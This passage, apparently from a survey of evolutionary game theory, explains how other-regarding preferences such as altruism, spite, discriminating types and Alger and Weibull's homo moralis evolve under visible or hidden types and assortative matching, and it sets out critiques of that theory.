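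### How far ordinary altruism can go

In Salahshour and Couzin's *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents' behaviour depends on the other player's type even though their preferences don't. Each agent puts a weight δ between 0 and 1 on the other's fitness and 1 − δ on its own. Agents see each other's δ, meet once and play a Nash equilibrium given their utilities.

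Let R be the fitness from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting on a cooperator and S from cooperating with a defector. An agent then prefers to cooperate

- with a cooperator if δ > (T − R)/(T − S)
- with a defector if δ > (P − S)/(T − S)

A conditional cooperator, who cooperates only with cooperators, needs a δ above the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator and below the threshold for cooperating with a defector. Such a δ exists only if R + P > T + S. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0, so no δ meets both conditions, and the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also cooperate with a defector, and selection favours defectors.

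If R is 4.5 instead of 3, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, and an agent with a δ of 0.15 is a conditional cooperator. Cooperation then evolves in simulations of 10,000 agents who all start selfish, but the mix of types keeps cycling. Two conditional cooperators could both cooperate or both defect, and Salahshour and Couzin assume that they randomise. With a δ of 0.15, each cooperates half the time and they earn about 2.6 on average. Unconditional cooperators earn 4.5 against conditional cooperators and against each other, so they multiply. This makes defection profitable, and once defectors are common, conditional cooperators do best again.

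So the solution in the paper's title works in only some prisoner's dilemmas. Clannish agents cooperate with each other in the rest too, because they can care a lot about their own kind without caring about defectors.

### Residents who punish every newcomer

Herold and Kuzmics use almost exactly the model of Dekel and colleagues but let an agent's utility depend on the other's type as well as on both actions. Preferences about other people's preferences can be contradictory. Suppose a spiteful player is happy exactly when an altruist is unhappy, and the altruist is happy exactly when the spiteful player is. Then the spiteful player is happy exactly when he is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by first listing the types and then giving each type a utility for every pair of actions against every type on the list.

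Herold and Kuzmics's main result uses the minmax payoff, the highest fitness a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a defector never gets less. They show that if types are visible often enough, every strategy that gives two players more than their minmax payoff when both use it has some discriminating type that makes it stable.

They give such a type two sets of preferences. Among its own kind, its utility function makes the chosen strategy the only symmetric equilibrium. Against anyone else, it wants to minimise the other player's fitness. For example, suppose residents always want to do the opposite of what a fellow resident does. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to cooperate half the time, which earns them an average of 2.25. Against outsiders they defect. Mutants who cooperate with one another earn 3 when they meet,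 but at most 1 against residents. If mutants are 1% of the population and everyone sees everyone's type, they average at most 1.02, while residents average about 2.24.

This outcome is stable even though mutual cooperation would earn everyone 3. A population that cooperates only one time in ten and earns 1.29 is stable too. The definition of stability is also stricter than Dekel and colleagues'. Residents must all be of one type and have only one equilibrium among themselves. After any small invasion, every equilibrium must stay close to the old one and give residents strictly more than every newcomer.

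The conclusion that stable outcomes must be efficient therefore depends on excluding discriminating preferences. Even when such preferences are allowed, the handshake still works if residents earn exactly their minmax payoff. Residents who always defect can't punish mutants any harder than they already punish each other, so mutants who cooperate among themselves earn more than the residents.

Discrimination also makes cooperation less dependent on perfect visibility. Suppose clannish residents see the other player's type with probability p, and cooperate when they can't see it because the other player is almost certainly clannish. A mutant earns at most 1 when residents recognise it and at most 5 when they don't, so its average payoff is at most 5 − 4p. This is below the residents' 3 whenever p is above one half. With preferences over outcomes alone, mutual cooperation was unstable at every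 p between 0 and 1. In this game, residents only need to recognise that a mutant isn't clannish, not which type it is. This protection fails if a mutant can pass as clannish.

When types are hidden, a stable outcome must still be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, as Dekel and colleagues concluded. As p rises from 0 to 1, the range of stable outcomes may widen gradually or jump, depending on the game. If agents play many different games, residents can earn less than their minmax payoff in some of them, as long as they earn more than it on average. Herold and Kuzmics compare these results to a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about players who choose commitment devices that respond to each other, much as programs might read each other's code.

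### Why types that don't discriminate may not last

No type whose preferences concern only outcomes can meet the strict definition, which requires residents to earn more than mutants. A mutant can have the same preferences as the residents except when it meets a third type that doesn't exist yet. Until that type appears, the mutant earns exactly what the residents earn.

Herold and Kuzmics admit that this is a weak objection, since a tie does no harm by itself. But ties let a population change by chance. Suppose everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and has preferences over outcomes alone. Mutants then appear who would do anything to benefit a certain third type but otherwise act just like the residents. While that type is absent, the mutants earn the same as the residents, so they could gradually replace them. If the third type then appears, it earns 5 by defecting on the mutants,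 who earn 3 with each other.

This can happen in any game where one player can earn more than the most each player can earn when both use the same strategy. It can't happen in the coordination game from the previous section, because nobody can earn more than the 6 that each player gets when both choose A.

Fully discriminating residents resist this kind of drift by treating even a near-copy of themselves as an outsider. To do so, they must detect a difference in preferences that has never affected anyone's behaviour, which is much harder than telling whether someone is trustworthy. Herold and Kuzmics suggest thinking of types as visibly different "genetic codes". If residents can't tell near-copies from themselves, the copies can spread among them too.

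### Reciprocity towards kind and selfish types

A milder form of discrimination than minimising the fitness of all outsiders is to care more about people who are more altruistic. In *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, Sethi and Somanathan (1999) study reciprocators, who put a negative weight on the fitness of payoff maximisers and a positive weight on that of sufficiently altruistic people. They find that reciprocators can invade a population of payoff maximisers in a class of aggregative games, where an agent's fitness depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions. The published version (2001) gives this result both for random matching and for populations where similar types meet more often.

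Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, gives their formula. Agent i puts this weight on agent j's fitness:

[αᵢ + λ(αⱼ − αᵢ)] / (1 + λ)

Here α is an agent's basic altruism, between 0 and 1, and λ is how strongly agent i responds to the difference between agent j's α and its own. A payoff maximiser has an α of zero, so an altruist puts a negative weight on the payoff maximiser's fitness if λ is above 1. An earlier formula by David Levine, which fits several experiments, uses αⱼ instead of αⱼ − αᵢ. With that formula, an altruist can be less kind to a selfish person than to another altruist, but never spiteful.

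For example, suppose reciprocators with an α of 0.6 and a λ of 2 play the effort game with g = −1/2, where agents get in each other's way. They then put a weight of −0.2 on a payoff maximiser and +0.2 on each other.

| Pair | First agent's fitness | Second agent's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Two payoff maximisers | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Reciprocator and payoff maximiser | 0.1607 | 0.1558 |
| Two reciprocators | 0.1627 | 0.1627 |

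Rare reciprocators gain by being spiteful towards payoff maximisers, who back off, but the pair's total payoff falls. When reciprocators are common, they mostly meet each other, hold back and do better than payoff maximisers would. Sethi and Somanathan likewise find that reciprocity lowers efficiency when rare and raises it when widespread. They argue that its survival therefore depends less on the details of selection than the survival of pure altruism or envy does.

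These reciprocators beat payoff maximisers, but other reciprocators can still invade. The weight an agent puts on another depends on the other's α but not on the other's λ. In the example, residents put the same weight of 0.2 on a mutant with their α and a λ of 5 as they put on each other, but the mutant puts only 0.1 on them. It earns 0.1636 against them, more than the 0.1627 they earn with each other. Partial discrimination allows this kind of invasion, which Herold and Kuzmics' type prevents by punishing everyone who differs from it at all.

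### When reasoning costs something

All these agents choose a best reply given their preferences, but DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that an agent may do better by ignoring what the other player wants. For example, in the effort game with g = −1/2, suppose an agent always puts in 0.4, the effort two payoff maximisers would each choose. It doesn't lower its effort when it faces a spiteful agent, so nobody gains by showing it a spiteful preference.

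DiGiovanni and colleagues add such fixed-action agents to the altruistic and spiteful types from Bester and Güth's game. A population with the stable weight on the other's fitness still resists invasion, but so does a population that always takes the action payoff maximisers would settle on. In both cases, some mutants can do as well as the residents. With g = 1/2, for instance, altruists with a weight of 1/3 each put in 0.75, and an agent that always puts in 0.75 does equally well among them.

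If reasoning lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the tie breaks. Repeating an action takes less thought than working out a best reply, so the agent that always puts in 0.75 now outcompetes the altruists. But the best reply to a fixed 0.75 is about 0.69, so agents who put in less can invade. The only stable outcome is that everyone always puts in 0.667, as two payoff maximisers would.

Playing several games can reverse this result, since a fixed-action agent may need a separate action for each game while an altruist can use one weight in all of them. In simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, populations of ten agents played two versions of the effort game, with a penalty for each separate action. When the penalty was large enough, other-regarding preferences usually took over if efforts interacted strongly in at least one game. If g was near zero in one game, these preferences evolved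 only when g in the other was above about 0.1 or below about −0.1. When g was −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, the population became spiteful even if agents played the first game only a small share of the time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues chose the costs behind these results without measuring them. They set the cost of reasoning at 0.00001 and raised the cost per action until preferences almost always won, which happened at about 0.001 to 0.002. They concede that this ratio may look unrealistically large, but argue that learning a new habit for every situation could cost much more than a general ability to reason. Others have also found that social preferences evolve when agents must use the same preferences in different games. In *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007), agents play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide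 the money, and evolve a strong preference for reciprocating fair and unfair play.

Costs could also narrow the range of outcomes that discriminating types can sustain. Suppose recognising and punishing outsiders costs 0.3 per meeting. Residents who cooperate one time in ten would average 0.99 after this cost, less than the 1 that a simple defector gets even when they punish it. Clannish residents who always cooperate with each other would average 2.7 and remain stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar point about people who punish both defectors and those who fail to punish defectors. If the behaviour these punishers enforce is only slightly better than being punished, an agent can gain by accepting the punishment and saving the cost.

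### What can still be predicted

Herold and Kuzmics conclude that when types are visible, the approach has "almost no predictive power" over outcomes, apart from the minmax limit. It still predicts that the types that survive will discriminate between opponents by type.

A stability test starts with a population that already consists of discriminators, so it doesn't show that they could have become common. Clannish agents can become common in the prisoner's dilemma, because they lose no fitness by defecting against payoff maximisers. In the coordination game, suppose everyone is a payoff maximiser and plays A. A rare agent that wants to minimise outsiders' fitness plays B, and residents who see this also play B. The rare agent earns 2 while residents earn 6 with each other, so it dies out. Many outcomes that discrimination could sustain may therefore never arise, but finding out which ones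 do requires a model of how the population changes and which mutants appear.

Herold and Kuzmics suggest that discrimination could explain why separate societies play the same game differently. Such differences are weak evidence for the theory, because it would fit almost any customs that give people more than their minmax payoff.

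## Homo moralis: hidden preferences when like meets like

Clannish agents gain from cooperating with each other because they recognise their own kind. Mutants can also gain from each other when types are hidden, provided they meet often enough. A cooperator who can't tell partners apart has to cooperate with everyone, but if many of its partners are cooperators too, it may still earn more than the defectors around it. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that the type that survives under these conditions combines self-interest with a concern for what would happen if others acted as it does.

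### How often mutants meet mutants

When pairs form at random in a large population, a mutant with a rare preference almost never meets another who shares it. But people deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and pick up new preferences from them, so someone with a rare preference is more likely than other people to meet somebody who shares it. Economists call this assortative matching.

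The index of assortativity, σ, measures how strong this tendency is when mutants are vanishingly rare:

σ = Pr(a resident's partner is a resident) − Pr(a mutant's partner is a resident)

Residents then almost always meet other residents, so the first probability is 1, and σ is the probability that a mutant's partner is also a mutant. This second probability is 0 under uniform random matching and 1 if mutants meet only each other.

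For siblings, σ is 1/2 if each child takes its preferences from one of its two parents with equal probability. A child with a rare mutation nearly always has only one mutant parent, and its sibling takes after that parent half the time. For half-siblings, σ is 1/4. The calculation is the same whether children inherit genes or learn values from their parents.

People who aren't related also tend to seek out others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who set up partnerships after graduating. Suppose a class has 100 students, and a teacher changes the business ethics of 40 of them. Each graduate finds a partner within the class half the time. The probability that a graduate with the new ethics has a partner who shares it is then 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2. This holds however many other schools there are, so σ is about 0.2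 even though the new ethics is very rare among graduates as a whole. If each change in teaching influenced only one student, σ would be 0.

### What homo moralis wants

Homo moralis has the utility function

u(x,y) = (1−κ)·π(x,y) + κ·π(x,x)

where x is its own action and y is its partner's. The first term is the fitness it actually gets. The second is the fitness it would get if its partner also did x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality.

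With κ = 0 this is *homo oeconomicus*, the payoff maximiser. Alger and Weibull call the type with κ = 1 *homo kantiensis*, after Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. *Homo kantiensis* does whatever would be best if both players did it. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, it cooperates even with a partner who is certain to defect, because two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each.

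Homo moralis has correct expectations about what others will do and doesn't believe that its choice will influence theirs. It still gives some weight to what its own fitness would be if they did the same as it does, whereas an altruist cares about its partner's fitness.

### The theorem

Alger and Weibull let agents have any continuous utility function over the two players' strategies. The strategies must form a bounded set without gaps, such as all contributions from 0 to 10 or all probabilities of cooperating. Agents can't see each other's types, but they know how often they are likely to meet each type and how each type behaves, and they choose a best reply.

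1. Take homo moralis with κ = σ. Suppose it has only one best reply to any strategy that such agents would play among themselves. It is then evolutionarily stable against every type that would not, as a rare mutant, be content to act as the residents do. Residents earn strictly more than these mutants in every equilibrium, as long as the mutants are rare enough.
2. Suppose the set of types is rich, meaning that for every strategy there is a possible type that prefers it whatever its partner does. Take a type that has only one equilibrium strategy among its own kind. If homo moralis with κ = σ would never settle on that strategy, the type is evolutionarily unstable. Some mutant earns strictly more in every equilibrium, however rare it is.

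The key step in the proof is to write down what a rare mutant earns. Suppose residents play x and the mutant plays y. A share σ of the mutant's partners are mutants who also play y, and the rest are residents, so its average fitness is

(1−σ)·π(y,x) + σ·π(y,y)

This is the utility that homo moralis with κ = σ would get from playing y against x. Residents of this type already play the strategy that maximises it, so a mutant that plays anything else earns less. Because payoffs are continuous, this is still true when mutants are a small positive share of the population.

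The second part covers residents who play a strategy that homo moralis with κ = σ would not. Some other strategy then gives a rare mutant a higher average fitness than the residents get. A rich set of types includes one committed to that strategy, and that type can invade.

σ shapes residents' preferences, even though residents hardly ever meet a mutant, because those preferences determine which strategy residents settle on with each other. That strategy in turn determines what a mutant could gain by doing something else. The argument doesn't require anyone to care about the good of the group.

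As with the fixed-action agents described earlier, selection in a single game doesn't favour homo moralis over an agent that mechanically plays the same strategy. Alger and Weibull show that evolution leads to the same behaviour whether agents inherit preferences or strategies. But how a trait passes from parents to children can matter. Theodore Bergstrom had found in 1995 that siblings who inherit strategies act like homo moralis with a κ of 1/2, at least when the mutation is dominant. If it is recessive, they act as if they put a weight of 3/5 on their own actual payoff, 1/5 on the moral term and 1/5 on their sibling's payoff, as Alger and Weibull report in their survey.

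### Cooperation between siblings

In the prisoner's dilemma, let x be the probability that an agent cooperates and y the probability that its partner does. Its fitness is then

π(x,y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy

If both cooperate with probability x, each earns 1 + 3x − x². Homo moralis does best where a small increase in x no longer raises its utility:

−(1−κ)(1+y) + κ(3−2x) = 0

When two such agents meet, both choose the same probability, so y = x. Solving for x gives

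x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

This rises from 0 at κ = 1/4 to 1 at κ = 2/3. Agents always defect below this range and always cooperate above it.

| Degree of morality κ | Probability of cooperating | Fitness with own kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2.56 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 3 |

Unlike an expected-utility maximiser, homo moralis with a κ of 1/2 strictly prefers to randomise when its partner cooperates two thirds of the time, because the moral term depends on the square of its own probability of cooperating. It therefore has a single best reply, as the theorem requires.

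To check the prediction for siblings, suppose σ is 1/2 and everyone defects. A mutant that always cooperates meets another cooperator half the time and earns 3, and otherwise earns 0. It averages 1.5, which is more than the 1 that residents earn, so it can invade.

| Residents | Residents earn | Best strategy for a rare mutant | Mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | Always cooperate | 1.5 |
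| Always cooperate | 3 | Cooperate half the time | 3.125 |
| Cooperate two thirds of the time | 2.56 | The same as residents | 2.56 |

Residents who always cooperate are too moral for this σ. A mutant that cooperates half the time gains more by exploiting them than it loses when it meets another mutant. Among residents who cooperate two thirds of the time, a mutant earns 2.33 by always defecting and 2.5 by always cooperating, so both kinds of deviation fail.

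A committed cooperator earns 3σ among defectors, who earn 1, so it can invade only if σ is above 1/3. But defection becomes unstable once σ exceeds 1/4, because mutants can cooperate only some of the time. If σ is 0.3, a committed cooperator earns 0.9 among defectors, while a mutant that cooperates a third of the time earns 1.03.

The threshold is simpler if cooperating lowers one's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Homo moralis then cooperates when κ·b is more than c. With κ = σ, this is the rule that the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 for help between relatives, and Alger and Weibull named this type *homo hamiltonensis* after him.

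Assortative matching can also move a population out of an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose everyone plays B in the coordination game used earlier and earns 2. A mutant that always plays A earns 6 with other mutants and nothing with residents, so it averages 6σ, which exceeds 2 only if σ is above 1/3. Mutants that sometimes recognised each other could play A only when they did, but hidden mutants have to play it against everybody, so they need to meet each other much more often. When σ is below 1/3, homo moralis with κ = σ may settle on either A or B, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

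### Contributions and effort

In a public-goods game, two people each choose how much to contribute. Contributing x costs C(x), and both people get a benefit B that depends on the total. Two agents with a degree of morality κ contribute up to the point where

C′(x) = (1+κ)·B′(2x)

C′ is the cost of contributing slightly more, and B′ is the benefit each person gets from a slightly higher total. A payoff maximiser compares C′ with B′. Homo kantiensis counts the benefit twice, because the total rises twice as much if both people contribute more. Siblings with a κ of 1/2 count it one and a half times.

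For example, suppose a total contribution of t brings each person 12t − t², and contributing x costs 2x². Two payoff maximisers each contribute 1.5 and earn 22.5. Two people with a κ of 1/2 each contribute 1.8 and earn 23.76. Two Homo kantiensis each contribute 2 and earn 24, the most each person can earn when both contribute equally.

The same happens in Bester and Güth's effort game, in which an agent earns x(1 + g·y − x). Two homo moralis agents each exert effort 1/(2 − (1+κ)g), which is Alger's formula in the notation used here.

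| | g = 1/2 | g = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of two payoff maximisers | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Effort with κ = 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.364 |
| Best effort if both do the same | 1.000 | 0.333 |

Morality brings effort closer to the best level in both games. When g is negative, homo moralis limits its effort, whereas selection favoured spite when types were visible and matching was random.

If types are visible and matching is also assortative, the two effects combine. Alger describes a result, proved with Weibull, about agents who put a weight α on their partner's fitness. The stable α is above σ when efforts are strategic complements, below σ when they are substitutes, and equal to σ when neither player's effort affects the other's best choice. In the effort game with σ = 1/2, the only candidate for a stable α is about 0.77 when g is 1/2 and about 0.23 when g is −1/2. Siblings who compete for the same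 resource would therefore still be somewhat altruistic, while strangers competing for it would be spiteful.

With hidden types, the stable degree of morality is σ in every game. Alger and Weibull point out that, as a result, paying people to do the right thing changes their behaviour by changing their payoffs, but it doesn't change the degree of morality that selection favours unless it also changes who meets whom.

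### When payoff maximisers survive

If σ is 0, the stable degree of morality is also 0, and payoff maximisers resist any mutant that behaves differently, as in the earlier results for hidden types. Payoff maximisers can also survive when σ is positive if homo moralis would behave the same way, which happens in at least three kinds of situation.

- An agent's fitness doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The actual payoff and the moral term are then identical.
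- The players compete for a fixed sum. Two players who use the same strategy each get half of it on average, whatever that strategy is. The moral term is therefore constant, and any agent with a κ below 1 acts like a payoff maximiser.
- The game has only a few actions and σ is small. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, homo moralis defects up to a κ of 1/4, so payoff maximisers are safe from mutants who cooperate as long as σ is below 1/4.

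Payoff maximisers do much worse when actions vary continuously. Alger and Weibull show that any positive σ makes them unstable if they have only one equilibrium among themselves, an agent's own action has diminishing returns, and the other player's action always affects the agent's fitness.

But the mutants' advantage may be tiny. In the effort game with g = 1/2 and σ = 0.01, the most successful mutant earns only about 0.000003 more than payoff maximisers do.

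### Different partners, different morality

The value of σ can vary from one kind of interaction to another. Alger and Weibull conclude that the same person should be quite moral within the family, where σ is high, and quite selfish in a large anonymous market, where σ is low. This assumes that people can tell the situations apart and that their degree of morality can differ between them.

The stable degree of morality can also depend on a partner's group, if people can see that group but not the partner's preferences. Suppose the business graduates know who was in their class. When a graduate with the new ethics meets a classmate, the chance that the classmate shares it is 39/99, so the stable degree of morality between classmates is about 0.39. If a rare change affects only one class, mutants from different schools never meet, so the stable degree between schools is 0. Alger and Weibull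 note that the same reasoning applies to language, ethnicity, nationality and religion, though these applications may be controversial. People would treat members of their own group better without disliking outsiders or knowing any particular person's values.

Homo moralis can also handle situations in which one player is better off than the other, as long as either is equally likely to be in each position. Its strategy then says what to do in both positions. Suppose a coin toss gives one person a wealth of 9 and the other 1, and fitness is the logarithm of wealth. The rich person can give some of the money away. Homo moralis gives

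(9κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

if κ is above 1/9, and nothing otherwise. With a κ of 1/2 it gives 2.33, and homo kantiensis gives 4, which leaves both with 5. This looks like a concern for fairness, but a strategy of giving when rich would also benefit the agent when poor, if its partner used the same strategy. The moral term takes account of both cases, so morality works as a kind of insurance.

The theory is less informative about the ultimatum game. Payoffs change abruptly between accepting and rejecting an offer, and homo moralis usually has more than one best reply, so the theorem's conditions fail. Alger and Weibull find that an even split between two such agents is always a possible outcome but usually one of many, though it is the only one when κ is 1.

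### Larger groups

Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, extend the result to groups of any size. In a group of three, a mutant may be with zero, one or two other mutants. They call the list of probabilities of these outcomes the assortativity profile, again assuming that mutants are vanishingly rare in the population.

Homo moralis now has a list of weights instead of a single κ. Each weight applies to the fitness it would get if a certain number of the others, picked at random, replaced their own strategy with its strategy. In a group of three, the utility is therefore

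(weight 0) × fitness if nobody else switches + (weight 1) × average fitness if one other switches + (weight 2) × fitness if both switch

If its weights equal the assortativity profile, this type is stable against mutants who behave differently, and preferences that lead to behaviour different from this type's are unstable. As with pairs, this is because the utility function equals the average fitness of a rare mutant.

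If the types of a mutant's companions are independent of each other, σ is enough to calculate all the weights. When σ is 1/2, a mutant in a group of three has zero, one or two mutant companions with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But σ can also be 1/2 when either both companions are mutants or neither is, and the weights are then 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

Whether companions' types are correlated can decide whether cooperation gets started. Suppose contributing to a project costs 1, and each member of a group of three receives 3 if all three contribute and nothing otherwise. Nobody contributes at first. Then a mutant appears that always contributes, and each of its two companions is also a mutant with probability one half. If the companions' types are independent, both are mutants only a quarter of the time, so the mutant earns 0.75 − 1 on average, a loss of 0.25. If either both companions are mutants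 or neither is, it earns 1.5 − 1, a gain of 0.5. The average number of mutant companions is the same in both cases, but the project needs all three members, so it also matters how often both companions are mutants.

When every contribution to a project counts equally, the average number of other contributors is enough to work out whether a mutant gains by contributing. If a member gives up 1 to contribute and each of the group's three members then gets 0.6, a payoff maximiser won't contribute. With a σ of 1/2, a mutant contributor has one other contributor in its group on average and gets back 1.2, more than it gave up. In a group of ten, it would have 4.5 others on average and get back 3.3. Moral preferences can therefore survive in large groups, provided σ doesn't fall too far as groups grow.

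### Neighbours who are also rivals

So far we have taken σ as given. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, keep types hidden but derive σ from the structure of the population. The population is divided into many groups of equal size, which biologists call islands, with limited migration between them. They consider this a reasonable picture of most of human evolution, when people lived in groups of perhaps 5 to 150 adults.

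A new preference starts with a single person. If some of that person's children stay on the island, several people there will share the preference in the next generation, and they will deal with each other even though it is very rare elsewhere. But people who stay also compete for the same places. Suppose an island has room for ten adults and nobody leaves. If a mutant helps everyone there raise twice as many children, still only ten will find a place, and the mutant's family gets no larger share. The help would have done more for the family if the extra children could have settled elsewhere.

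Alger and colleagues therefore distinguish material payoff, such as income or calories, from fitness, which they define as the expected number of people in the next period who get their trait from a given person. When fitness is the measure, the surviving preference again combines self-interest with the moral concern of homo moralis. The moral part disappears if all the young migrate or groups are very large.

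When material payoff is the measure, and has only a small effect on fitness, the utility function generally has three parts:

- the agent's own material payoff
- the material payoff it would get if others in its group acted as it does
- the material payoffs of the others in its group

The third part, which is new, has a negative weight if people gain fitness by being better off than their neighbours, and a positive weight if they gain from their neighbours' success. A person can therefore be both moral and spiteful, for instance by doing a fair share of the common work while wanting the neighbours to have less.

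Conflict between groups changes this weight. When the risk of war is low, neighbours are mainly rivals for places on the island, and selection favours spite towards them. As the risk rises, having strong neighbours becomes more valuable. At one level of risk, the two effects cancel, leaving only self-interest and the moral concern, as in the original homo moralis. Above that level, selection favours altruism towards neighbours.

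Spite can also arise when people learn their preferences from others. Neighbours then compete for imitators instead of places, so someone who makes a neighbour less successful may be imitated by people who would otherwise have copied that neighbour.

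## Objections to homo moralis and tests on people

Homo moralis and altruists can both give up some of their own payoff in ways that benefit others, and in many games they behave identically. Alger and Weibull's theorem seems to imply that selection favours morality over altruism when players can't see each other's types and tend to meet others of their own type. Critics have disputed both this reading and the assumption that the matching pattern stays fixed.

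### Where morality and altruism part ways

Alger and Weibull show that when payoffs are smooth and two agents of the same kind choose the same action, an altruist with weight α and homo moralis with a degree of morality κ satisfy the same condition if α = κ:

π₁ + κ·π₂ = 0

As before, π₁ is the effect of an agent's own action on its fitness, and π₂ is the effect of its partner's action. An altruist takes account of π₂ because its effort benefits its partner, whereas homo moralis does so because it imagines its partner making the same effort. In the effort game with g = 1/2, two altruists with a weight of 1/2 each put in an effort of 0.8, and so do two homo moralis with κ = 1/2.

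The altruist and homo moralis behave differently if, for example, the partner puts in nothing. The altruist then puts in 0.5, as a payoff maximiser would, because effort can't help a partner who isn't working. Homo moralis puts in 0.667 and earns 0.222 instead of 0.25, without benefiting anyone.

Alger and Weibull give a starker example, which Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Two players each choose one of two actions. If they choose the same one, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who takes the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. *Homo kantiensis*, the type with a κ of 1, takes each action half the time, because if both players do this, each averages 0.75, the most they can get when both use the same strategy.

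Suppose a perfectly moral agent visits a country where everyone takes the first action. It earns 0.5 on average, and its hosts earn 1. A payoff maximiser would always take the second action, earning 1 and giving its hosts 2, and so would an altruist who cares about both players equally. The hosts are better off with a selfish visitor than with a perfectly moral one.

### A mutant that tosses a coin

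Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, offer a counterexample to the theorem. Two people contribute x and y to a shared project, and the one who contributes x earns approximately

3.36·(x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) − x²

The exponent of 4 makes the larger contribution count for more. With a σ of 1/2, homo moralis residents each contribute 1.5 and earn 3.75. A mutant that equally likes contributing 1.45 and 1.55, and tosses a coin to choose between them, earns 3.75124 on average.

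Randomising raises the mutant's average cost by 0.0025, because cost rises with the square of the contribution. But unequal contributions produce more in this game than equal ones with the same total, so the coin toss also raises the mutant's average benefit. The increase is about 0.0025 when it meets a resident and about 0.005 when it meets another mutant, who tosses a separate coin. Half its partners are mutants, so its average benefit rises slightly more than its average cost. Homo moralis misses this gain because it only considers what would happen if both players contributed the same amount.

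Akdeniz and colleagues call this a minor failure and suggest fixing it by allowing only mutants whose utility functions are concave near equilibrium. A concave function has no separate peaks, so such a mutant has no reason to randomise between two contributions.

They also question the theorem's exemption for mutants that are content to act as residents do. Such mutants might copy the residents only while they are extremely rare. In one of their examples, the mutants contribute slightly more than residents once they make up a share ε of the population, and they then earn ε²/4 more. At a share of 1%, this advantage is only 0.000025, but it is enough for the mutants to spread.

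### Stable because there is nothing to compare

In a follow-up, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) accept that the theorem holds as stated, because its definition of equilibrium lets each type choose only a single contribution, which rules out the coin toss. They now object that this restriction makes the definition of stability too easy to satisfy.

The definition requires a stable type to earn more than rare mutants in every equilibrium, so a type with no equilibrium qualifies without any fitness comparison. When σ is 1/2 and contributions must be at least 1, homo moralis has no equilibrium with its own kind once the exponent in the project game exceeds about 6.79. Altruists with a weight of 1/2 have none once it exceeds about 2.72. Each type therefore counts as stable above its threshold. Below about 2.72, both types contribute 1.5, so selection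 favors neither.

To get a real comparison, Akdeniz and colleagues allow more kinds of equilibrium, including ones in which the two players take different roles. In a simple example from their 2020 paper, each player earns four times the larger of the two contributions, minus the square of their own. A coin toss decides who takes the high role and who takes the low one.

With a σ of 1/2, homo moralis contributes 2 in the high role and 1 in the low role. The contribution of 1 is wasted, since the partner already contributes more. Homo moralis makes it because it would be useful if the partner also contributed only 1. Altruists with a weight of 1/2 contribute 3 in the high role and nothing in the low role.

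| Residents | Residents earn | Rare mutant | Mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homo moralis | 5.5 | Altruist | 6.5 |
| Altruists | 7.5 | Homo moralis | 6.5 |

Altruists can therefore invade homo moralis, but not vice versa. Akdeniz and colleagues get the same ranking when players in the project game can randomise instead of taking roles. In that version, altruists earn more wherever the two types behave differently.

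But *homo moralis* could imagine that its partner follows the same plan for both roles, instead of contributing the same amount. It would then contribute 3 in the high role and nothing in the low role, as altruists do. Alger and Weibull's model allows this because a strategy can be a plan for both roles, and they use such plans themselves. If a coin toss assigns roles in Rubinstein's example, two *homo kantiensis* always choose different actions and average 1.5 instead of 0.75.

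This version of homo moralis resists invasion, but it also loses most of its difference from altruism. Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium between two such agents is also an equilibrium between two altruists with a weight of σ. The version for randomising players has a short proof:

1. Suppose homo moralis makes some contribution x slightly more likely. This changes its actual payoff, which has a weight of 1 − σ, in proportion to what x earns against its partner.
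2. In the moral term, which has a weight of σ, both players make x more likely. That term changes in proportion to what x earns plus what a partner earns when facing x.
3. The total effect is what x earns plus σ times what the partner earns. This is an altruist's utility from x.
4. If some other contribution gave an altruist more utility than the ones in use, homo moralis would also gain by shifting towards it. So when homo moralis has nothing better to do, neither does an altruist.

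The reverse isn't true, because altruists can stay in an inefficient outcome that homo moralis would leave. In the coordination game used earlier, homo moralis with a σ of 1/2 abandons the inefficient outcome B. An altruist with a weight of 1/2 keeps playing B, because switching to A alone would lower its own fitness by 2 and raise its partner's by 3, which the altruist values at only 1.5. Mutants that always play A can therefore invade the altruists.

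So the criticism undermines the claim that selection favours morality rather than altruism, because the behaviour that survives could usually come from either. It doesn't show that altruism generally beats morality. The theorem's prediction about behaviour is less affected, provided that the model's strategies include all the plans and lotteries that mutants can use.

### When people can change whom they meet

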